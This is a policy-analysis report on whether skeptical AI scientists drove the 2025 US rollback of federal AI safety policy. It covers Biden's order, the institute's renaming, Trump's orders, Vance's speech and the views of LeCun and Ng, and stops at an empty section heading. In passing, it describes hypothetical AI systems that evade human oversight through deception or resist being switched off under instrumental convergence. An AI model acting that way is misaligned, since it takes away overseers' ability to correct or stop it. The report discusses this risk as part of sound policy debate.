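# Did skeptical AI scientists drive the 2025 US federal turn away from AI safety?

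## Federal AI safety policy before 2025 and four explanations for its reversal

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the United States government treated the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models, as a federal responsibility. President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of these models to report their safety tests, and the Commerce Department founded a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to examine the models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2025, his Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials in his administration also began deriding people who warn of AI catastrophe as "doomers".

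AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. Some of the most eminent consider it a pressing danger. Since 2023, other recognised researchers, whom this report calls the skeptical scientists, have publicly disputed that it is near, likely or a sound basis for regulation. Trump's policy suited the skeptics in some respects, which raises the question of whether they brought it about. But firms that disliked regulation, officials who wanted to stay ahead of China in AI, and the Republican Party, which had campaigned against Biden's AI order, all had their own reasons to want it.

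### How catastrophic risk reached the agenda

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model (Goudarzi, 2023). Several heads of leading laboratories did not sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

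On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) featured the scientists most prominently. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who also holds the award and led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

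The sentence asked for no particular law, which is probably why people with such different interests could sign it. Altman had gone further that month and asked Congress to regulate the industry, according to InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*. To people already suspicious of the big laboratories, an executive who warns of extinction and then asks for rules seems to be protecting his own business. They accuse leading laboratories of stirring up fear to shut out rivals, a form of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them.

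The Biden administration responded to the warnings gradually. In July 2023 it obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a summit in Britain, in the week that Biden signed his order. The declaration's signatories acknowledged that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause catastrophic harm. Besides the scientists' warnings, a Tom Cruise film about a rogue machine added to Biden's worries, according to his former deputy chief of staff (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*).

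### What the order required and what the institute did

Executive Order 14110, dated 30 October 2023, set out eight principles covering areas such as security, workers' interests, civil rights and privacy. In its strictest requirement, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and told the Commerce Secretary to demand regular reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

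The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines that term to cover general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is closest to what Hinton and Bengio feared.

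Companies had to report their training plans, who held the trained model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing guidance, the results had to include any tests on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself. An interim threshold covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order gave nobody the power to license a model or block its release.

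The U.S. AI Safety Institute had no such power either. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and told it to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and provide places to test them (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, 2024), but the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

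By January 2025, most of the executive order's work was over because agencies had written the reports it called for. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told the press. The reporting duty was the main provision still in force, so revoking the order was in good part symbolic.

The order also combined two programmes. One dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the other with discrimination, consumer protection and workers. A scientist who thinks that loss of control is a fantasy has an argument against only the first, while a politician who dislikes federal equity policy has an argument against only the second. Either could welcome the repeal, so the repeal alone is weak evidence of whose argument influenced the decision.

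### When governments follow experts

Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on knowledge and power, set out a theory of how scientists influence governments through "epistemic communities". These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Officials turn to them when they face a problem they cannot assess, often after a shock. The experts explain the problem, rule out some options and sometimes tell officials what is in their interest. If experts also gain posts in the bureaucracy, their influence can outlast the shock. The protection of the ozone layer is one of the cases in Haas's collection. The events of 2023 look much like the start of another, with ChatGPT as the shock and the AISI as the beginnings of an institution.

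Haas also observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, politicians tend to decide on political merits. He added that officials sometimes seek advice only to legitimise what they already plan to do, which also lets them blame the experts if it goes badly. But he thought that experts brought in for political reasons may still steer policy towards goals the officials never had. It is hard to say how often any of this happens, because most research on epistemic communities has focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases, as Cross (2013) argued in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*.

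In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a less flattering way for scientists to influence policy. Tobacco companies, and later opponents of climate regulation, could delay regulation without winning the scientific argument, as long as a few scientists with good credentials kept telling the public that the question was open.

The AI dispute differs from those over smoking and climate in at least two ways. The dissenters on smoking and climate opposed a large body of measurements and a near-consensus of specialists. AI researchers had no consensus on catastrophic risk in 2023, and the case for it rested largely on argument and forecasts about systems that nobody had yet built. LeCun was a prominent researcher, not a marginal figure found by a trade association. Industry's role also differed, since cigarette makers paid to spread doubt, whereas the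 heads of three leading AI companies signed the warning. The narrower point that an interested party can make use of a scientist who is sincere, and who may be right, still applies.

### The four explanations at their strongest

**Scientific dissent.** One explanation is that federal safety policy rested on the authority of scientists and was reversed when leading scientists disagreed about the danger. Officials cannot judge for themselves whether a future AI system might escape human control. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio warned that one might, and ignoring them would have looked reckless. Once researchers of equal standing said publicly that the danger was remote, officials could ignore the warnings without looking reckless.

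**Industry lobbying.** Some firms and investors faced the reporting duty or feared that heavier rules would follow, and they had money, access and a concrete stake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump backer who sits on Meta's board, criticized the order's scrutiny. This explanation is plausible only for particular companies and investors, because the industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered for government testing. Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale, called the order overly long in January 2025, but he declined to name anything harmful in it and said he strongly agreed with parts of it.

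One explanation is the race with China. On this view, leadership in AI may decide military and economic power, so rules that slow American laboratories help Beijing. In 2021, a national commission led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt had already urged the country to win the AI race and recommended caution about regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Trump's first administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2020, and Biden's Commerce Department expanded those controls four times, by Siddiqui and colleagues' count. Both presidents wanted to beat China, but Biden thought safety testing was compatible with doing so. The explanation is therefore incomplete without a reason why Trump did not.

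**Partisan politics.** New presidents often undo their predecessors' signature acts. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and his campaign platform accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, a complaint that tied it to conservative anger about "woke" chatbots. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who helped shape Biden's AI policy, called the decision a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". But Trump kept Biden's January 2025 order on building data centers and told reporters that it sounded like something he would like, so he was not scrapping everything Biden had signed. A more plausible partisan explanation is that Republicans repealed what they had come to regard as left-wing.

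### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation leads one to expect different things.

| If the main driver was | Dates | Official wording | Appointments | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific dissent | Politicians commit to repeal after they encounter the skeptics' case | Officials argue that the danger is remote or unproven, and cite researchers | Skeptical scientists gain posts or advisory seats before the decisions | Officials adjust as scientific opinion and evidence move |
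| Industry lobbying | Commitments follow donations, meetings or the threat of a costly rule | Officials talk of burdens, cost and innovation | Investors and executives take the key posts | Officials spare firms from rules even where China might gain |
| The China race | Decisions follow Chinese advances | Officials name China and speak of dominance | National security specialists take the key posts | Officials restrict what helps China even where American firms lose sales |
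| Partisan politics | The promise appears in the campaign, before any review of the policy | Officials attack Biden and left-wing ideas | Loyalists take the posts, whatever they think about AI | Officials keep or revive similar measures under their own name |

The wording is the weakest of these tests, because officials choose words to persuade and can mention China without giving anything up. Actions that hurt a group they favour are better evidence. Chip exports are the obvious case, because a government would restrict them if it put the race with China first and allow them if it put its chipmakers first.

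The explanations can also be true together. Andreessen said in the summer of 2024 that he feared the country would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while "China lights up on this". His remark combines an investor's interest with a geopolitical argument. If a lobbyist made the same case and also quoted a skeptical scientist, three of the four explanations would apply at once.

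Asking whether the scientists mattered is not enough, because they may have been a cause, an enabler or a justification. Suppose a town council closes its swimming pool and an engineer has reported a crack in the wall. The same report could have played any of these roles. If the councillors had planned to keep the pool open and the report changed their minds, the engineer caused the closure. If they had wanted for years to close it to save money and the report made it safe to vote for closure, she enabled it. If they had already voted to close it and then cited her report in the press release, she supplied a justification.

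These cases differ in the sequence of events and in what people intended at each step. Political scientists call the search for such evidence process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts the evidence by how much it proves. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing doesn't prove it. A murder suspect must have been in town, for example, but so were thousands of others. Finding a "smoking gun" comes close to proving an explanation, but not finding one weakens it only somewhat, since a guilty person may have got rid of the gun. Most evidence is a "straw in the wind", which shifts the odds a little. Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid, and a 2019 addendum to the article stresses that rival explanations need not exclude one another.

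A smoking gun showing that skeptical scientists drove the reversal would be a memo or testimony in which an official who had planned to keep the safety policy says a researcher changed his mind. Conversations between officials and researchers seldom leave a public record, so failing to find such evidence would not settle the question. The hoop test is easier to apply because it depends on dates. If Trump and his advisers committed to repeal before the skeptics' case reached them, the skeptics did not cause that commitment, although they may still have made it easier to carry out or defend.

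## What changed in 2025 and the reasons the official documents give

The Trump administration changed federal AI policy in 2025 through two executive orders in January, a speech by Vice President JD Vance in February, a Commerce Department announcement in June, a national strategy and an order on "woke AI" in July, and an order against state AI laws in December. No official argues in these documents that catastrophic risk is remote, though officials could have said so if scientists had persuaded them of it. They complained about the burden of regulation and left-wing bias in AI, and they wanted American dominance. Vance added that big companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves.

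### Two orders in January

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions, including Executive Order 14110 on AI. The AI order is 59th on the list, between one on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions over the West Bank. In the opening statement of purpose, Trump attacked "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), open borders and "climate extremism". The document mentions AI only in the title of the revoked order.

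The order ended developers' duty to report their training plans and red-team results, and did not replace it. Trump told agency heads to carry out the 78 revocations by ending "unlawful and radical DEI ideology", which has no obvious connection to a company's tests for biological weapons. He also told two White House policy directors to review all agency actions under the revoked orders and to propose more Biden measures for repeal within 45 days. The 78 revocations included the order under which Biden had run the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the formal panel through which scientists advise a president. In March Trump notified Congress that he had revoked the AI order, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

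This looks like one party undoing the other's work, which is decent evidence for the partisan explanation. But Trump left Biden's order on data centers off the list. It stayed in force until 23 July, when Trump replaced it with an order of his own, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of the federal code. So someone chose which of Biden's AI orders to revoke, but the document doesn't show who or why.

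Trump gave reasons three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that existing policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He did not name China or cite any scientist.

The order required three officials (the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser) to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and identify whatever might obstruct the dominance policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies buy and govern AI, and the three officials had 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. The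 review's only test was whether a measure got in the way of American dominance. An official could apply it without forming a view on whether the risk behind the measure was real, and a safety programme could pass if somebody thought it useful. That is probably part of why AISI, which was created a few days after Executive Order 14110, outlived that order.

The fact sheet that accompanied the order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), was harsher. It said that Trump was "fulfilling his promise" to revoke a "dangerous" order that imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It also made a small error in saying that he was revoking Biden's order that day. He had revoked it on the 20th, and the new order refers to it as already revoked, so the White House published its reasons for the revocation after the fact.

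The word "unnecessary" is the closest thing in the fact sheet to a judgement about risk. Officials did not explain whether they considered rules unnecessary because the danger was imaginary, because companies already tested their models voluntarily, or because they disliked rules. They presented the new policy as a continuation of Trump's AI orders of 2019 and 2020, which he signed years before the scientists' public quarrel over extinction.

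### Vance in Paris

On 11 February Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the British summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. He said he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, which the British summit was named for. The speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), is the fullest statement of reasons that any senior official gave in the first half of the year. It had no legal effect, but the United States declined to sign the summit's closing text, as did Britain, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025).

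Vance's four main points were that American AI should remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. He used European law as his example of excessive regulation, saying that the Digital Services Act obliges American companies to police "so-called misinformation" and that the cost of complying with Europe's privacy law weighs on small firms. His example of ideological bias was image generators that had drawn George Washington as black. He also warned against "authoritarian regimes" that steal AI and use it for surveillance and propaganda. He did not name China, but his allusions to cheap cameras and 5G equipment can hardly refer to any other country.

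Vance also made an argument that was not in the January orders. He said that the people who most aggressively demand regulation are very often those who already dominate the market, and that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians ought to ask whom the rules would benefit. This charge of regulatory capture can hold even if the danger is real. A model could be capable of helping someone build a weapon, and the company that warns about it could still want a rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet. A politician who accepts the charge can therefore discount the warnings of Altman or Amodei without taking a side in the scientific dispute. He would still have to deal with the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, who were not running an incumbent firm and whom Vance did not mention.

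"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said, in a passage about power plants and chip factories. Near the end he described holding the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said that weapons like it are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty in the right ones, and he included AI among the things that people might think dangerous. The comparison treats the danger of AI as a matter of who holds it, and leaves out the fear that a system might escape its owner's control, which a sword can't do. But Vance never said that this fear was unfounded, and he closed by saying that "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window".

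### The institute gets a new name

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that AISI would become CAISI, replacing "safety" in its name with "standards" and "innovation". He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion piece the following day.

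Lutnick's complaint is hard to match with what the institute had done. AISI had no power to regulate, so any regulations that limited innovators came from elsewhere. He also gave no example of censorship. His reasons make more sense as a complaint about Biden's AI policy in general, since the institute was the most visible part of it that remained.

The department listed six tasks for CAISI. Five involve testing AI systems or making them more secure, including voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of American and foreign models. The sixth was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI would stay inside NIST, as NIST (2025) repeated in a briefing to its advisers that month.

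The department also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Unlike Biden's order, this list doesn't name nuclear and radiological weapons, perhaps because the department gave CAISI only unclassified evaluations to lead. It also omits the evasion of human control, which is more telling. A skeptical scientist would probably choose a word like "demonstrable" to separate a model that can write an exploit today from one that might someday deceive its makers. But an agency of measurement scientists might choose the same word without any prompting, since they can only measure what someone can demonstrate. The list also begins with "such as", so it doesn't rule out work on other risks.

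Some of the change in vocabulary came earlier. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement it offered to outside researchers working with the institute. According to Wired, the new version no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted, and it asked researchers to give priority to reducing ideological bias. This is a journalist's account, so it deserves less weight than a signed order. If the report is right, NIST dropped "safety" and "fairness" together, which suggests that the drafters did not distinguish between the two programmes Biden had combined. It also suggests that they were following Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems free of ideological bias, and not a finding about catastrophic risk.

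People who followed the institute disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In a second piece, published in July, Carvao (2025) called it a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The department's list mostly supports the first reading of the institute's daily work, but Carvao better describes what the government now wanted from that work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the institute would pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems and continue testing for safety and vulnerabilities.

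### The Action Plan and the order on "woke AI"

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, signed by science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its goals are nonbinding, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte told clients in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), so agencies had to take further steps before anything changed.

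America's AI Action Plan begins by stating that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its introduction compares the contest to the space race. The plan says Executive Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". By then, the order's opponents feared the regulation that might follow it. The plan recommends that agencies ask businesses which rules hinder them, repeal the rules they can, and review the Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden to make sure that none rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

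America's AI Action Plan also gave a new reason for the revocation. It quoted Vance's remark that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", then added: "That is why President Trump rescinded the Biden Administration's dangerous actions on day one." Vance made the remark three weeks after day one. He may have been describing what Trump had thought all along, but Trump wrote nothing about incumbents in either January order. Over six months, the stated grounds for the revocation had gone from nothing specific to AI, to barriers and bias, to the self-interest of large companies. Reasons added after a decision look more like justification than cause, though officials may have held them from the start without writing them down.

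The plan is the first of these texts in which officials named China. They wanted CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and they devoted a section to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. They also wanted American open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, to become global standards. They argued that startups can use such models without depending on a supplier, that governments and businesses can run them on sensitive data, and that academics need them for rigorous experiments. The last argument reflects a scientific interest, and many researchers had made it too, but officials credited none of them.

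America's AI Action Plan recommends revising NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". It does not recommend removing references to catastrophic risk.

On the same day, Trump signed *Executive Order 14319* (White House, 2025), on bias in the AI models the government buys. It covers only federal purchasing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The budget office had 120 days to write guidance, and later contracts must make the vendor pay the cost of removing a model that breaks the rules. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the instructions it gives the model. Trump limited the order to procurement because, he wrote, the government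 "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

Trump wrote that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". In 2023 scientists had used similar language in the debate about whether AI might cause human extinction. One of Trump's examples was a model's answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), kept to the complaint that DEI makes models less accurate. According to Time, Trump said at the signing that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness, and strict impartiality".

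### The order against state AI laws

Trump's last major AI order of the year, issued on 11 December, targeted state AI laws. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. The Commerce Secretary was to list state laws that conflict with federal priorities and withhold part of the federal broadband money from states that have them. The order did not cancel any state law, which would have taken a court or Congress. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill, as FedScoop reported, and later that month the Action Plan still included a promise not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

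Officials gave cost as the reason, writing of protecting innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime resulting from varying State laws". The order opens with a promise of "dominance across many domains", according to the text reproduced by the aggregator ThreatCluster. It also says that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. The three complaints from January therefore reappeared in December. States regulate AI for many purposes, from hiring to deepfakes, and the argument about the cost of fifty different rulebooks applies to all of them. Officials could make it without deciding whether any particular risk was real.

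### Classifying the reasons

The table below shows which reasons each text, read as a whole, gives for AI policy, excluding passing mentions. "Burden" means a complaint that rules slow AI developers or cost them money. "Bias" means a complaint about ideological slant or censorship in AI or in the rules for it. "Dominance" means a claim that the United States must stay ahead of other countries. "Capture" means a charge that established firms want regulation for their own benefit. A yes in the last column requires a statement that catastrophic risk is remote, unproven or exaggerated. Officials' words that fall short of this but that a skeptic might welcome appear in quotation marks.

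| Text (2025) | Burden on innovation | Bias or censorship | China and dominance | Capture by incumbents | Doubt that catastrophic risk is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14148, 20 January | No | Only DEI in government | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14179, 23 January | Yes | Yes | Yes, China unnamed | No | No |
| White House fact sheet, 23 January | Yes | Yes | Yes, China unnamed | No | No ("unnecessary") |
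| Vance's speech (Roll Call), 11 February | Yes | Yes | Yes, China unnamed | Yes | No ("hand-wringing about safety") |
| Commerce Department statement on CAISI, 3 June | Yes | Yes | Yes, China unnamed | No | No ("demonstrable risks") |
| AI Action Plan, 23 July | Yes | Yes | Yes, China named | Yes, quoting Vance | No |
| Executive Order 14319, 23 July | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order on state laws, 11 December | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

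Bias in AI is the most common complaint, appearing in seven of the eight texts. Burden and dominance appear in six each, and capture in two, one of which is quoting the other. The last column, for denials of the danger, is empty. Counting "hand-wringing" as a denial would change one entry but not the overall pattern by much.

The counts do not measure motive. The eight documents come from a small group of people who borrowed one another's phrases, so the documents are far from independent evidence. The counts also cannot rank the explanations. Burden, dominance and bias correspond to industry lobbying, the China race and partisan politics, but officials usually gave all three reasons together, sometimes in the same sentence. The table is more useful for distinguishing these three explanations from the fourth, scientific dissent, which predicts an argument that hardly appears in the documents.

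The January orders, Vance's speech, Lutnick's statement and the "woke AI" order don't name any researchers or cite any research papers. The footnotes in the Action Plan's introduction and opening chapters cite executive orders, statutes, Vance's speech and NIST's risk framework, which the plan's drafters cited because they wanted to change it.

### What continued

Officials spoke harshly about AI safety but continued much of the safety work begun under Biden. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In the Action Plan, officials also looked beyond demonstrable risks, writing that the government must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and that this "will require constant vigilance".

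The plan has a section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output, and robustness is its ability to keep working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was to lead new programmes on these problems with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department. Researchers worried about loss of control had been asking for such work for years, but officials instead stressed the value of interpretability for national security and defence, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. A commander can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, which is a good reason to study control even for someone who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy.

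The plan also had sections on evaluation, responding to AI incidents, biosecurity, and keeping the government "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from an association of privacy professionals, reported that officials called rigorous evaluations a "critical tool" for measuring reliability in regulated industries and wanted new measurement methods and guidelines for agencies testing their own AI. The Institute for Law & AI praised the plan's passages on interpretability, standards and evaluation. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists interpretability, evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. Some of this had support in both parties. Staff of the House Science Committee (2026) later noted that many recommendations in an earlier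 House report, which the Democrat Ted Lieu had helped to release, agreed with the plan, including those on evaluations.

Once the reporting duty was gone, the government depended on developers cooperating voluntarily. The Action Plan recommended that the intelligence agencies and CAISI collect information on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications", but it did not restore the duty that had supplied such information about American projects. The plan's safety sections were also recommendations, so their effect depended on the money and staff that agencies later committed to them.

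A skeptical scientist might recommend something close to this combination of voluntary testing, research and no mandates, since someone who doubts that catastrophe is near needn't object to measuring what models can do. It would also suit a company that dislikes reporting duties but likes free government help in finding flaws, and a security official who worries about weapons but does not want to slow American laboratories. If officials had been acting on the belief that talk of dangerous AI was nonsense, they would have had little reason to keep the testing programme, and even less to add research on control.

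### What official texts can't reveal

Executive orders give instructions to agencies, usually with a short statement of purpose, and seldom cite research. Biden's 2023 order followed months of public warnings from Hinton, Bengio and other scientists but names none of them. If scientists clearly influenced that order, the lack of names in Trump's orders is only weak evidence that skeptical scientists had no influence. Speeches and strategy documents have more room for such references, so their absence from Vance's speech and the early chapters of the Action Plan is somewhat more informative.

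Officials also choose which of their reasons to publish. "Innovation" and "dominance" sound better than a donor's request or a wish to undo Biden's policies, and a politician whom LeCun had persuaded that AI would not escape human control might still prefer to talk about George Washington. The published texts would look much the same whichever of these motives was at work. They don't show who compiled the list of 20 January, who suggested the word "demonstrable" to the Commerce Department, or whose work Vance's speechwriters had been reading.

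The formal documents do not mention skeptical scientists, which suggests that officials did not rely on them to defend the new policy, since a justification has to be public. The omission is only weak evidence against an enabling role. An official who felt free to ignore Hinton because other eminent researchers disagreed with him had no need to say so in an executive order, and had good reason to talk about jobs and China instead. If a scientist changed an official's mind outright, the evidence would most likely be in drafts, emails and meeting notes, and American law keeps most presidential records closed to the public for at least five years after a president leaves office.

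## Which scientists disputed catastrophic risk, and what they asked for

Trump's officials named no skeptical scientist in their main explanations of the new policy, but skeptics had been disputing catastrophic risk in public since 2023. The policy only partly matched what these scientists asked for. The best-known skeptics doubted that AI would soon escape human control, yet nearly all of them wanted governments to regulate AI in some way, and several wanted stricter rules than Biden's. Only Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng asked for something close to what Trump did, and even they accepted rules on how people use AI.

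### LeCun's two arguments

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun thinks a system cannot learn how the physical world works or how to plan reliably that way, so making it larger will not make it as intelligent as a person. In his view, human-level AI would need a different design, which nobody has built. In June 2023 he told the BBC that asking how to make it safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He also thinks people's wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers could give even a very capable machine goals that keep it obedient.

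Researchers who fear loss of control answer that nobody knows how long the missing design will take to find, and that someone might find it before anyone has worked out how to control it. They also argue that a machine wouldn't have to want power to resist its operator. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a system with a harmless goal might still resist being switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. LeCun replies that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives. The two sides disagree about whether engineers could do so reliably, and check that they had, in a machine more capable than themselves, and nobody could settle that by experiment in 2023.

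LeCun's second argument is political. In a post on X in October 2023, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He said that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research on AI. The catastrophe he feared was a small number of companies controlling AI.

The two arguments are independent, since open-weight models could be worth protecting even if AI is dangerous, and AI could be harmless even if Altman's motives were good. Together they led LeCun to conclude that governments may regulate products that use AI but should not regulate research and development, and above all should not restrict open-weight models.

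He had not changed his mind by 2026. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, though he called them useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding. He accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He compared people who would block the technology to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press. He said doomsday security scenarios did not worry him, because people had also fixed the spam and scams that came with email.

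The email comparison works for harms that arrive in small amounts and leave time for repair. It doesn't help much with the harm Hinton and Bengio describe, since nobody can learn from an irreversible accident.

### Ng and the electric motor

Ng helped found Google's AI lab and later ran AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. He had been dismissing these fears since at least 2015, when he likened worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In November 2023 he told the Washington Post that fears of extinction give governments cover to pass regulations, and that he regretted not pushing back harder (republished in Stars and Stripes, 2023). "I just have a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct," he said. This is weaker than LeCun's argument about how the systems work, because it describes only what Ng can imagine.

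Ng wants governments to regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compares a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that because the motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will put it in a bomb, governments should regulate the products that use the motor.

Shortly after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Ng wrote that the country needed laws to make AI applications safe, fair and transparent, but that it was a mistake to require companies to report once they used more than a set amount of computing power. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," he wrote, arguing that small firms without compliance departments would eventually cross the threshold. He also objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act because he thought it treated a general-purpose technology as a security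 threat. The main practical effect of Trump's repeal was to end the reporting requirement, which Ng had opposed fourteen months earlier.

His approach doesn't cover dangers that don't come through a product. Someone who downloads a model and uses it to plan an attack with a pathogen sells nothing that a regulator inspects. The attack is already illegal, but a ban is poor protection if a single success could kill thousands of people. Only the developer can test for the dangerous ability before anyone else has the model, and Biden's order asked developers to report the results.

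### Skeptics who wanted more rules

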